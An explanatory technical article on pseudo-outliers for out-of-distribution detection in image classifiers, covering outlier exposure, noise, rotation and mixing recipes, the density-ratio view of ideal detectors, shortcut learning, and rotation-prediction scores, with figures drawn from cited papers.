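# Pseudo-outliers made by transforming or mixing training data

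## What are pseudo-outliers, and what are they for?

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns every picture to one of a fixed list of classes. A pseudo-outlier is a training picture that an engineer has altered or blended with another so that it can stand in for a picture that belongs to none of those classes. The engineer might turn a photograph on its side, cut it into squares and shuffle them, add noise, or lay a second photograph over it. Pseudo-outliers are meant to help the classifier abstain instead of guessing when it receives an unfamiliar picture.

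### A classifier with no way to decline

Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. A CIFAR-10 network computes ten raw numbers for each image, and the softmax function converts them into ten probabilities that add up to 100%. The network has no "none of these" output, so if a user submits a picture of an apple, it still divides the full 100% among airplanes, birds, trucks and the other seven classes.

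Networks often assign a high probability to one class even when the input belongs to none of them. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits. Its top class received a probability of 91% on average, whereas an even split of 10% per class would have signalled doubt. They attribute this to the exponential function in the softmax, which turns small differences between the network's raw outputs into large differences between probabilities. This is a serious fault in a system meant to abstain, because a wrong answer at 91% confidence triggers no check. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the example of a food classifier to which users upload selfies, and a more serious one of a self-driving car that should hand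 control to the driver in a scene unlike any in its training.

In-distribution (ID) images come from the same source and classes as the training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) images come from elsewhere, which in this field mostly means they show classes the network never learned.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector decides whether to abstain by computing a single number for each input, the detection score, and comparing it with a threshold. The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the classifier's highest class probability. It needs no extra training, and *COOkeD* (Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues, 2025) still describes it as a widely used baseline.

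Suppose a classifier gives five ID images MSPs of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and four OOD images 0.93, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.40. If the system abstains below a threshold of 0.80, it correctly rejects three of the four OOD images but wrongly rejects one of the five ID images. A different threshold would give a different trade-off, so researchers usually report a measure that covers all thresholds, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that the detector scores a random OOD image as more unfamiliar than a random ID image. In 17 of the example's 20 pairs of one OOD and one ID image, the OOD image has the lower MSP, so the AUROC is 85%. Guessing would give 50%, and perfect separation would give 100%.

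The other common measure, the false-positive rate at 95% detection (FPR95), uses one strict threshold, and papers define it differently. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) counts OOD images as the positive class, so its FPR95 is the share of ID images wrongly rejected when the threshold catches 95% of OOD images. In the example, the threshold must be above 0.93 to catch all four OOD images, which also rejects two of the five ID images, a rate of 40%. Yang and colleagues and *DiffAug* (2023) count ID images as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of OOD images wrongly accepted when the threshold keeps 95% of ID images. On the same nine scores, the threshold must be just below 0.60 to keep all five ID images, which also accepts two of the four OOD images, a rate of 50%.

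The AUROC is the same under either convention, but the second is closer to practice because an engineer has plenty of ID images for setting a threshold and no sample of the unexpected images the model will meet. *AOE* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the threshold this way, as a cut-off that typically keeps about 95% of ID images.

MSP does better on these measures than the 91% figure might suggest. When Hendrycks and Gimpel tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on scene photographs, its average confidence was 72%, far too high for pictures outside all ten classes. The AUROC was still 95%, because genuine CIFAR-10 images tended to score higher. The probability is therefore fairly useful for ranking images, even though it is a poor measure of confidence on its own.

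### Two kinds of unfamiliarity

An image can differ from the training data through semantic shift, where it shows a class missing from that data, or covariate shift, where the class is known but the lighting, style or image quality has changed. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as independent axes. For example, a bicycle is a semantic shift for a system with no bicycle category, while nightfall is a covariate shift if the objects in view still belong to known categories.

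In most OOD detection research, the system is meant to reject only semantic shift. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for comparing detectors, hold that a classifier should still recognise a blurry dog as a dog. Yang and colleagues mention medical imaging as an exception, since a cautious designer may prefer to reject anything that departs from the training conditions. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) contrasts the classical aim of finding new classes with the more recent aim of finding inputs on which the classifier will fail.

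The same two axes separate near-OOD from far-OOD images. Near-OOD images differ from the training data in class but look much like it, while far-OOD images also look different. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues use two other collections of small object photographs as near-OOD sets, CIFAR-100 (a sister dataset with 100 different classes) and Tiny ImageNet. Their far-OOD sets contain handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. Wan and colleagues report that plain MSP on CIFAR-10 has an AUROC of 88.0% for near-OOD images and 90.7% for far-OOD images. The labels are partly a matter of convention. ImageNet's 1,000 classes leave no obvious boundary between near and far, so Zhang and colleagues sorted the test sets for it by how difficult they were for detectors.

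*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) shows that detectors built to find new classes rely heavily on covariate shift. This works on far-OOD images but causes errors when a familiar class appears in new conditions. This is a problem for pseudo-outliers because nearly every simple alteration changes how an image looks, but only some change what it depicts.

### Outlier exposure, and why people want substitutes

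Ordinary training does not reward low confidence on strange images, so whatever doubt the MSP reflects is a by-product. Outlier exposure, the method of Hendrycks and colleagues, adds the missing reward. The network learns its normal task on ID images and, at the same time, learns to spread its probabilities evenly over a separate set of outliers. For a classifier with K classes, training minimises

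average over ID images of [ −log p(y | x) ] + λ × average over outliers of [ −(1/K) Σ log p(k | x′) ]

Here p(y | x) is the probability the network gives to the correct class y of the ID image x. The sum runs over all K classes for the outlier x′, and λ sets the weight of the second term (0.5 in the image experiments). With ten classes, the second term has a minimum of about 2.30, reached when every class receives 10%. If the network instead gives one class 91% and the other nine 1% each, the term rises to about 4.15. Training therefore pushes the probabilities for outliers towards an even split, which lowers their MSP and lets the detector identify them.

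Hendrycks and colleagues took their outliers for CIFAR-10 from 80 Million Tiny Images, a huge collection of web images. With these outliers, the average AUROC over eight kinds of OOD test data rose from 89.3% to 97.8%, and the average FPR95 fell from 34.9% to 9.5%. Researchers still judge pseudo-outliers against real auxiliary outliers like these, which are separately collected images with no connection to the task.

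Gathering and cleaning a collection of real outliers takes work, which *FodFoM* (2024) cites as a reason to manufacture outliers instead. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, had to remove every image that also appeared in CIFAR. Mistakes are also easy to make. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that in the first version of the OpenOOD benchmark, the training outliers shared classes with the OOD test images, which turned detection into ordinary supervised classification.

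The choice of outlier collection also matters. In *Towards Trustworthy Dataset Distillation*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2023) tried several with a classifier trained on only ten synthetic images per class. The AUROC was 63.4% without outliers, between 66% and 67% with random noise or images of house numbers, and 70.1% with 300,000 varied web images. Variety seems to matter more than quantity, since Hendrycks and colleagues lost almost nothing by using only 50,000 of the tiny images.

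A more worrying problem is bias towards the collected outliers. When Hendrycks and colleagues exposed a CIFAR-100 classifier to their web images, its AUROC against random noise rose from 64.7% to 95.7%, but against CIFAR-10, the near-OOD case, it rose only from 75.4% to 75.7%. Wan and colleagues report a similar gap for outlier exposure on CIFAR-100, with 99.89% against Tiny ImageNet and 76.70% against CIFAR-10. Such large gaps suggest that the network learned what certain outliers look like better than the limits of its own classes.

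For some tasks, such as detecting images of undiscovered diseases, no suitable collection of outliers exists. *BootOOD* (2025) notes that even carefully chosen outliers may miss the fine distinctions that a near-OOD task depends on.

Altering the training images avoids the search for outliers and gives an unlimited supply that shares the camera, resolution and subject matter of the real data. But the alteration may leave a trace, such as grain or seams between patches, and the network may learn to detect only this trace, an easy cue called a shortcut. When Hendrycks and colleagues used noisy copies of training images as outliers, for example, the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and detected new kinds of OOD image no better than before.

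### The recipes

| Recipe | Operation | Preserves | Destroys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise or blur | Disturb the pixel values at random, or smooth them | Layout and, at mild strength, the object's identity | Fine texture; at high strength, the object too |
| Rotation | Turn the image by 90, 180 or 270 degrees | Every part of the object and how the parts fit together | The usual upright orientation |
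| Patch shuffling (jigsaw) | Cut the image into equal patches and put them back in random order | Colours, and the texture inside each patch | The object's overall shape |
| Erasing or replacing the object | Blank out, blur or paint over the foreground | Background and setting | Some or all of the object |
| Mixup and CutMix | Average two images pixel by pixel (mixup), or paste a rectangle of one into the other (CutMix) | Faint outlines of both images (mixup); intact regions of both (CutMix) | A single clear subject |
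| Averaging many images | Take the pixel mean of a large group of training images | Typical colours and the broadest layout | Edges, contrast and nearly every recognisable object |

Each row covers several variants. Ma and colleagues cut their jigsaw images into six to eight patches, while Hendrycks and colleagues cut theirs into sixteen. Smaller patches leave less of the object intact. *FodFoM* erases objects by using an object-detection model to locate the foreground, then blurring it so that only background remains. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a method that blends a single photograph with rotated copies of itself.

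Some researchers mix features, the numbers a network uses internally to represent an image. *OOD Aware Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2023) pairs the features of each ID image with the closest features from a different class and mixes them in proportions centred on one half. Choosing the closest features places the mixture between two similar classes, where outliers are hard to distinguish from ID images.

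### Four jobs for an altered image

The same altered image can be used in different ways. The simplest is to treat it as an outlier for the network to reject. Altered images replace the collected ones in the second term of the formula above, and the network learns to assign equal probability to every class when it sees them. Ma and colleagues call this Pseudo-Outlier Exposure. A variant of outlier training adds an extra class to the classifier and assigns all outliers to it.

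In some methods, the network learns to name the transformation applied to an image and isn't trained to reject anything. For example, it receives each image upright and at three other angles, and learns to identify the rotation. At test time, the engineer shows it a new image in all four orientations and adds up the probabilities it gives to the correct answers. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) describes this score for transformations in general. A low total is taken as a sign that the image is unfamiliar, because the network should be better at identifying rotations of the kinds of objects it was trained on. Salehi and colleagues caution that the transformed versions should overlap with one another as little as possible. A plain ball, for instance, looks much the same at every angle, so the network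 can only guess the rotation, even if it was trained on balls.

Altered images can also serve as negatives in contrastive learning, a way of training a network by comparison that does not require class labels. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, its representation. From every image in a batch the engineer makes two lightly altered copies, for instance by cropping and changing the colours. Two copies of the same image form a positive pair, and training pulls their representations together. Copies of all the other images are negatives, and training pushes them away. In its simplest form the loss for an image x with positive partner x⁺ is

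−log [ exp(sim(x, x⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(x, x′)/τ) ]

where sim is the cosine similarity of two representations, the sum runs over the positive and all the negatives, and the constant τ controls how sharply the loss separates close from distant images. Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, put rotated copies into the batch as additional negatives, so that a photograph of a horse has to end up far from the same photograph on its side. They call an alteration that moves images away from the training distribution in this way a shifting transformation, and they combine the method with the task of naming the turn.

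The remaining use of pseudo-outliers is in tuning, where the altered images never enter training. An engineer has to set quantities such as λ by trying several values, and choosing them on the OOD test images would bias the test results. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore tuned on validation outliers that they made themselves: uniform noise, the pixel averages of random pairs of images, jigsaws, speckled copies, and copies with shifted or inverted colours. Their paper discards noisy copies as training material, but memorisation is not a problem in tuning because the network never trains on the images. Settings chosen this way may still favour detectors that are good at noticing alterations. For their CIFAR benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues instead tune on real photographs, using 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from classes that the OOD test set excludes.

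### The opposite of ordinary augmentation

Ordinary data augmentation, which is older than pseudo-outliers, also alters training images. It flips, crops or recolours a picture but keeps the label, so the network learns to ignore the change and still recognises a mirrored car as a car. *Exploiting Autoencoder's Weakness to Generate Pseudo Anomalies* (2024) says that augmentation adds examples to existing classes, while pseudo-anomalies add a new class. A network trained to reject altered images as outliers, to name the alteration or to treat the images as negatives has to register the change. Pseudo-outliers used for validation test whether it does.

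The same operation can produce either augmented training data or pseudo-outliers, depending on how the result is used. Given an equal blend of a cat image and a dog image, ordinary mixup trains the network to predict 50% cat and 50% dog, whereas outlier exposure with ten classes trains it to predict 10% for each class. Rotation can also be used both ways, and Tack and colleagues found that it harmed detection as an augmentation but improved detection as a source of negatives.

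So the engineer has to decide which changes alter the meaning of a picture. Ma and colleagues point out that if an alteration leaves the object recognisable, the supposed outlier is really an ID image, and training the network to treat it as an outlier can make it worse at classifying normal images. They therefore use only corruptions strong enough to change what the picture shows. Techapanurak, Dang and Okatani (2021), in *Bridging In- and Out-of-distribution Samples for Their Better Discriminability*, grade alterations instead of sorting them into two groups. They first measure how accurately a network trained on clean images classifies the results of each alteration, then use that accuracy to set a soft target for training, so that a mild blur is treated as less of an outlier than a severe one.

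## What does training against altered copies teach in principle?

For any alteration, a short calculation gives the exact probabilities that a network perfectly trained with outlier exposure would output. The alteration affects these probabilities only through a ratio of two densities.

### The ideal classifier

Let p(x) be the density of ID images at x, roughly how often the ID source produces an image like x, and let q(x) be the density of pseudo-outliers at x. Let p(c | x) be the true probability that an ID image x belongs to class c, and let f(c | x) be the network's output probability for that class. Let w be the outlier weight, written λ in the earlier formula.

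ID images pull the network's output at x towards the correct class with strength p(x), while pseudo-outliers pull it towards an even split with strength w q(x). Together they contribute the loss

−Σ [ p(x) p(c | x) + w q(x)/K ] log f(c | x)

where the sum runs over the K classes. The probabilities must add up to 1. At the minimum, moving a sliver of probability from one class to another must leave the loss unchanged, and this happens only when each f(c | x) is proportional to the bracket in front of its logarithm. The K brackets add up to p(x) + w q(x), so the best probability is

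f*(c | x) = [ p(x) p(c | x) + w q(x)/K ] / [ p(x) + w q(x) ]

An engineer could instead train a separate binary detector, whose single output d(x) is the probability that x is an original and not an altered copy. With equal numbers of each, the loss at x is −p(x) log d(x) − q(x) log(1 − d(x)). Its slope is zero where p(x)/d(x) = q(x)/(1 − d(x)), which gives

d*(x) = p(x) / [ p(x) + q(x) ]

For an image that plainly belongs to one of ten classes, and with w = 0.5, the two formulas give these values:

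| Densities at x | Classifier's confidence | Binary detector's output |
|---|---|---|
| q = 0 (only originals look like this) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| p = 10q | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| p = q | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| q = 10p | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| p = 0 (only altered copies look like this) | 0.10 | 0.00 |

In the middle row, for instance, the confidence is (1 + 0.05)/(1 + 0.5) = 0.70.

*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) proves the formula for the classifier and shows that many other methods reduce to the same ratio. If the classifier has an extra class for outliers, the ideal probability of that class ranks images exactly as the binary detector does. The same holds for energy-based training, which uses the outliers to adjust a score computed from the network's raw outputs.

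The MSP after outlier exposure is slightly different. If r stands for p/(p + wq), it equals

1/K + r × [ highest p(c | x) − 1/K ]

so it is high only if the image resembles the originals more than the altered copies and also clearly belongs to one class. Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate the weakness of this with one-euro coins, which have a national side and a side common to all countries. A classifier that names the issuing country can only guess from the common side, so it gives every country the same probability. If its training outliers are poker chips, it learns to do the same for them, and its MSP can't tell a coin from a chip. A binary detector can.

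In practice, the choice of method mattered little. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks using OpenImages, a collection of about nine million web photographs, as outliers. Averaged over seven kinds of test data, the FPR95 (here the share of OOD images wrongly accepted) was 15.2% with outlier exposure, 16.5% with an extra class and 16.0% with a binary detector trained jointly with the classifier. Without outliers, it was 53.0%. The main decision for an engineer is therefore which q to use.

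### What the ratio leaves out

The loss trains the network to distinguish between samples of p and q. Neither formula has a term for new classes, so an image of an unknown animal affects training only if p or q is large near it.

This limit applies even to real outliers. When Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a binary detector on its own to separate CIFAR-10 from OpenImages, it had an AUROC of 99.99% on new OpenImages photographs but only 58.6% on CIFAR-100, not far above guessing. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier trained without outliers reached 89.6% on CIFAR-100, and outlier exposure raised this only to 90.0%. Nearly all the near-OOD performance came from the classifier's uncertainty about which class to choose, which is the second factor in the MSP formula. A good near-OOD score after training with pseudo-outliers is therefore weak evidence that the network learned anything from them,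 unless the same network scores lower when trained without them.

Suppose next that the transformation leaves the distribution unchanged, as a quarter turn does for close-ups of sand. Then p = q everywhere, and the binary detector's best output is 0.50 for every image. The classifier's best MSP becomes 1/K + [highest p(c | x) − 1/K]/(1 + w). With ten classes and w = 0.5, a confidence of 1.00 falls to 0.70 and a confidence of 0.55 falls to 0.40. Confidence drops for all images, but their ranking by confidence stays the same, so the AUROC doesn't change.

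A transformation can also do this to only part of a dataset. Rotating a handwritten 6 by 180 degrees makes it look very like a 9, so a network trained to reject upside-down digits would have to lower its confidence in ordinary 9s. Upside-down 4s would not cause this problem.

### A novel image, where both densities vanish

Training a CIFAR-10 network against noisy copies of its own images doesn't directly constrain its output on a clean photograph of an apple. CIFAR-10 has no apple class, and adding noise to a truck doesn't produce an apple, so the density of the training images, p(x), and the density of the noisy copies, q(x), are both practically zero there. Since the loss at x is weighted by p(x) + w q(x), training doesn't penalize any answer for the apple. The network still outputs something, but only as a side effect of what it learned from the training images and their noisy copies.

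The ratio of two tiny densities can still have a definite value, even one that is badly wrong. *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Lau, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector trained on healthy patients and patients with high blood pressure. Very low blood pressure is rare among the healthy patients but even rarer among those with high blood pressure, so the detector classifies a patient who has it as normal.

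Suppose, for example, that healthy readings centre on 120 and sick ones on 160, each in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. At a reading of 120, p is about 3,000 times q, but at 80 it is about 26 billion times q. The ideal detector therefore gives a patient at 80 a higher probability of being healthy than a patient at 120. Altered images can mislead a detector in the same way. If the pseudo-outliers all lie on one side of the ID data, the detector rates a novel image on the other side as safer than a typical ID image.

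Lau and colleagues fix this by adding synthetic anomalies spread evenly over the whole input space, so that q never falls to zero. If half of the anomalies in the example are uniform between 40 and 240, the detector's ideal output at 80 falls from almost 1 to about 0.005, while at 120 it stays at 0.94. They also prove that uniform anomalies help learning. Where normal data and known anomalies touch without overlapping, the ideal output jumps at the border, and a network can't approximate that jump closely. Adding uniform anomalies smooths it out.

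This is easy to arrange for a blood-pressure reading, but a CIFAR image consists of 3,072 numbers, and sampling uniformly over all their combinations almost always produces static rather than a picture. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a binary detector to separate CIFAR-10 from uniform noise. The loss fell almost to zero within a few epochs (passes through the training data), and the detector then identified uniform noise perfectly, with an AUROC of 100%, but scored 47.3% on CIFAR-100.

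Another comparison in the same experiments shows how arbitrary scores in the gap can be. With q constant, p/(p + q) ranks images exactly as p does, so a model that estimates the density of ID images directly should agree with the detector trained against uniform noise. Instead, the detector had an AUROC of 71.2% on house numbers and 34.7% on photographs of classrooms, while the density model (a variational autoencoder) had 21.0% and 83.0%. Bitterwolf and colleagues attribute these differences to random fluctuation, because neither kind of training constrains the model on such images.

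### How a shortcut arises

If the loss doesn't determine the network's answer for a novel image, the answer depends on which features the network relies on. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) analyses when a learned rule carries over to new data. In one example, a network is trained to distinguish cats from dogs using photographs whose top-left pixel always happens to be red. The rule "cat or dog" fits the training data, and so does the rule "cat or dog, but swap the answers if the pixel is yellow". When the pixel is yellow, the two rules give opposite answers, and only the first is correct.

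The theorem covers rules that depend on only a few features of the input. Any such rule that fits a large enough set of training examples perfectly will also do well on new data, provided that the features it uses and those the true rule uses are distributed as they were in training. All other features may change in any way. The condition must include the learned rule's features because of cases like the red pixel.

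Pseudo-outliers break this condition. Suppose the noise is strong enough to hide the object:

| Image | Grainy? | Shows a known object? | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training photograph | No | Yes | Accept |
| Very noisy copy | Yes | No | Reject |
| Clean photograph of a new class | No | No | Reject |

Only the top two rows occur in training, and "reject if grainy" and "reject if no known object is visible" both fit them without error. The two rules differ only on the bottom row, where the image is not grainy and shows no known object. Training never included this combination, so the theorem gives no guarantee for it.

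A preference for simple rules, which Aaronson and colleagues use to rule out the red-pixel trick, doesn't help here and may do harm. Grain is visible in any small group of neighbouring pixels, whereas recognising a known object takes a large part of the image. Once the network has learned to detect the grain, its loss on the pseudo-outliers is close to zero, so training does little to make it learn about objects. Weak noise makes this worse because the object stays visible in the altered copy. Of the two rules, only "reject if grainy" then fits the training data, so the shortcut is the correct solution to the training task.

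A shortcut doesn't always cause failure. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (2026) analyzes a small mathematical model in which a learner can follow either a stable signal or a shortcut.

In the 2026 model, when the signals are noisy, the learner switches to the shortcut if the shortcut's average correlation with the label in training exceeds a threshold, γ. The switch leads to failure only if the correlation in the new data is below γ, and the learner does worse than chance if that correlation is negative. Grain correlates perfectly with the outlier label in training. A detector that relies on grain will score very well if the OOD images at test time are also grainy, but it can only guess if they are clean photographs of new classes, because grain then doesn't distinguish the images it should reject.

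*Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)* (Yao, Han and colleagues, 2024) expresses the same danger as a term in an upper bound on a detector's test error. Among all detectors that do as well as possible on the ID images and the training outliers, the term measures how far the worst one departs from the ideal detector on the test data. More training shrinks other parts of the bound but not this term, because a grain detector is already among the best on the training task. Adding outliers of a new kind can shrink it, because detectors that miss the new kind are then no longer among the best.

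The theorem supports using varied outliers, but reducing the bound on worst-case error needn't reduce the error of the network an engineer actually trains. Yao and colleagues also assume that the training outliers are a subset of the genuine OOD inputs. That assumption can fail when the alterations are mild, because a cat photo with a little added noise is still a picture of a cat and not an OOD input.

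Trained networks show this dependence on particular features. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, a 2025 critique, describes a network trained only on airplanes, cats and trucks.

One set of experiments used dogs as the out-of-distribution (OOD) class and scored each image by the distance of its features from those of the training data. The AUROC was 53.7%, because the training task had not required the network to learn features that distinguish dogs from cats. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, keeping only the 32 feature directions that best exposed one OOD dataset improved detection of that dataset but worsened detection of textures and wildlife photographs.

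### Noise as a training outlier

The clearest negative result for pseudo-outliers comes from Hendrycks and colleagues, who tried using noisy copies for outlier exposure and found that the classifier merely memorised the noise. They mention the attempt only in passing and give no scores. They claim only that Gaussian noise fails to teach a general notion of unfamiliarity when the ID data is complex, so it might still work on simpler data.

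Bitterwolf and colleagues ran a closely related experiment. They trained a binary detector to separate CIFAR-10 images from copies with 10% of their pixels randomly changed. Its AUROC was 100% on uniform noise, but 66.1% on classrooms, 57.2% on OpenImages, 55.1% on house numbers, 47.1% on CIFAR-100 and 44.4% on blurred noise. The detector had learned to find isolated wrong pixels, and it performed close to chance on images without them. It was trained without class labels, so these results show what the detector learned from the altered copies alone, without the help of a classifier's uncertainty.

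*RODEO* (2025), which compares sources of training outliers for detectors meant to withstand deliberate attacks, supports the same conclusion. On unattacked CIFAR-10 images, the AUROC was 64.4% with Gaussian noise as the outliers and 87.3% with ImageNet photographs. On handwritten digits, it was 60.1% with noise and 90.0% with photographs. Digits are among the simplest images, so simple content alone doesn't seem to make noise an effective source of outliers.

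Real outliers can contain shortcuts too. Hendrycks and colleagues found that detection in their text experiments improved significantly when they first made the outlier text more like the ID text. Without this step, they suggest, the network may use easy cues to a passage's source to satisfy the training objective in an unintended way. For one language model, they converted the Wikipedia outliers to lower case and removed every character that never occurred in the ID text; otherwise, a single capital letter could have identified an outlier.

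Bitterwolf and colleagues report an image version of the problem. Shrinking the outlier photographs with a different resizing method from the one used for the ID images lets the binary detector reach 100% training accuracy without learning anything that transfers to other OOD datasets. The difference between two resizing methods is almost invisible to a person, and an alteration applied to every pseudo-outlier and to no ID image is a far more obvious cue.

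### Where noise did work

Hendrycks and colleagues cite an earlier method that benefited from noisy inputs. In *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty*, Hafner, Tran and colleagues (2018) wanted to make networks that predict a number less certain far from their training data. They made a noisy copy of each training input and trained the network to give a wide range of possible answers for it, centred on the correct answer for the original. This made the network less certain at the noisy input without losing its best guess.

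Nobody can sample every unfamiliar input, but it may be enough to teach a model uncertainty near the boundary of its training data. The hypothesis is that the model will then also be uncertain about everything beyond that boundary.

They tested the method mainly in active learning, where the model picks which examples to have labelled. One task was to predict a wavy curve from a single input variable, with training data available only in two bands. Outside the bands, a Bayesian network (one that represents uncertainty about its own weights) had an average error of 0.75, and an ordinary network had 1.46. Models with the noise method did better than both. The other task was to predict flight delays from eight variables, starting with ten labelled flights and adding ten at a time. The noise method also improved predictions on later flights in this task, and it helped the Bayesian network at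 every noise strength they tried.

The advantage disappeared when Hafner and colleagues trained on all 700,000 flights. The Bayesian network had an error of 24.59 minutes without the noise method and 24.71 with it. They say uncertainty estimates matter less when plentiful training data resembles the test data. They judged the models by their predictions, not by how well the models detected unfamiliar inputs, so the results don't directly contradict the failures on images.

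The number of input variables explains much of the difference. An input with one variable has no texture. A noisy copy of the value 0.9 is another value, perhaps 1.4, and only its position can distinguish it from the training data. Suppose the training inputs lie evenly between 0 and 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. In the middle of that range, the ideal binary detector outputs 0.59. At 1.5, where noisy copies still land but originals never do, it outputs 0. The detector therefore separates the two sources by distance from the data, which is the cue the engineer wants the network to use.

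At an input of 5, both densities are again practically zero, so the loss barely constrains the output. But a smooth function of one variable that has been trained to output "uncertain" at 1.5 will often do the same at 5, because there is almost no data beyond the band to train it otherwise. The boundary hypothesis is plausible in this setting because the boundary consists of a few points, and noise covers all of them.

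In an image with 3,072 values, adding independent noise with standard deviation σ to every value moves the image a total distance of about 55σ, because the square root of 3,072 is about 55. Along any single direction chosen in advance, such as the line from a photograph of a horse to a photograph of a camel, the noise typically moves the image by only about σ. Almost all of the movement just adds static, which the network can recognise by comparing neighbouring pixels, because natural photographs vary smoothly from pixel to pixel. Training against noisy copies therefore teaches the network a part of the boundary that new classes never cross.

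Better-placed artificial outliers might cover more of the space outside the training data. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a method that trains an image generator alongside the classifier to produce images near the edges of its classes. On CIFAR-10, the average AUROC rose from 88.1% to 89.6%, but the share of in-distribution images wrongly rejected when 95% of outliers were detected also rose, from 32.3% to 37.3%. When they then exposed the same network to real web images, the AUROC reached 97.2% and false rejections fell to 11.8%. Hafner and colleagues left image classification to future work, for which they proposed replacing independent noise with correlated noise, such as mixup.

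## Why does it help to tell rotated images from upright ones?

A network trained to reject noisy copies learns to detect noise, and one trained to reject rotated photographs could likewise learn to detect only tilt. It would then accept an upright photograph of an unfamiliar object, such as an apple. Rotation became useful for OOD detection when researchers instead had the network predict the angle of each image and judged new images by how well it did.

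Suppose the training photographs appear equally often at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and let p_r(x) be the density at x of photographs turned by angle r. The ideal probability for that angle is

p_r(x) / [ p₀(x) + p₉₀(x) + p₁₈₀(x) + p₂₇₀(x) ]

For a CIFAR-10 network shown an apple, all four densities are practically zero, so training determines the answer no more than it did with outlier exposure. This does less harm here because a network that predicts rotation angles must get all four rotated copies of the apple right before the apple looks fully familiar, and pure guessing would achieve that once in 256 tries. A network that only accepts or rejects images can easily accept the apple by chance.

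This kind of detection works only if the network predicts rotation angles poorly on new classes. If it infers the angle from a feature that new classes share with the training classes, such as bright sky along one edge, it will predict just as well on unfamiliar images, and the detector will accept them.

### What it takes to name an angle

*Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations* (Gidaris, Singh and Komodakis, 2018) proposed the task as a way to learn image features without class labels. The paper argues that a network can't do the task well unless it can find the main object, recognise its type and parts, and has learned how such objects are usually oriented in photographs. To detect that a horse is upside down, for instance, it helps to have learned that horses stand on their legs.

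A computer can turn an image by a quarter turn just by rearranging its pixels. This avoids the traces that resizing leaves, which a network can easily detect and use as a shortcut. Quarter turns also give most photographs a single right answer, because people usually photograph things upright.

Gidaris and colleagues trained a network to identify rotations of CIFAR-10 images, froze its early layers, and trained a classifier on their features to recognise the ten classes. The classifier reached 91.2% accuracy, compared with 92.8% when they trained the whole of the same architecture with class labels and 72.5% when the frozen layers were random. The early layers had therefore learned a good deal about the objects from the rotation task, without class labels.

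The features most useful for recognising objects are mostly in the middle of the network. In a version with five blocks of layers, a classifier using the second block's output reached 89.8% accuracy, compared with 50.4% for one using the last block's. Gidaris and colleagues assume that the late layers specialise in rotation. This matters for detection because a score based on the network's rotation predictions comes from those late layers.

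### From one class to a labelled classifier

Golan and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection Using Geometric Transformations*, turned the naming of transformations into a detector. They trained each network on images of a single class, such as horses, and used 72 transformations: every combination of four rotations, an optional mirror flip, and nine shifts (including no shift) by a quarter of the image's height or width. Their simple score is the average probability of the correct answer over all 72 versions of the new image,

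n(x) = (1/72) Σ P(T_j | T_j(x))

where T_j(x) is the image after transformation j. With rotations alone, a new horse might receive 0.98, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.90 for the four correct angles, an average of 0.95. A truck might receive 0.70, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.55, an average of 0.50.

Their full score also takes account of the wrong answers. For each transformation i, they fit a Dirichlet distribution, which describes lists of probabilities that add up to 1, to the network's outputs on the training images. They then measure how typical the new image's outputs are. Apart from a constant, the score is

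n(x) = Σ_i Σ_j (α_ij − 1) log P(T_j | T_i(x))

where the α_ij are the fitted parameters. If the network often confuses two transformations on ordinary horses, the same confusion on a new image counts for little. The simple score did only slightly worse, and later work has mostly kept to it or something close.

Golan and El-Yaniv tested the method on CIFAR-10 by treating each class in turn as ID and the other nine as OOD. The AUROC averaged 86.0%, ranging from 72.4% for cats to 95.7% for cars, against an average of 64.8% for the best earlier method in their comparison. Each network was trained on only one class, so uncertainty between known classes, which accounts for much of near-OOD performance elsewhere, can't explain these results. On larger photographs of cats and dogs, the average was 88.8%, while the best earlier method was barely above guessing at 52.5%. The method did poorly on mixed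 classes, such as the CIFAR-100 group "non-insect invertebrates", where its AUROC was 58.0%.

Three small experiments with handwritten digits probe the explanation. Each network had only two versions of a digit to tell apart:

| Training digit | OOD digit | Versions to tell apart | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | Normal and mirrored | 95.7% |
| 8 | 3 | Normal and mirrored | 64.6% |
| 8 | 3 | Normal and shifted by seven pixels | 91.9% |

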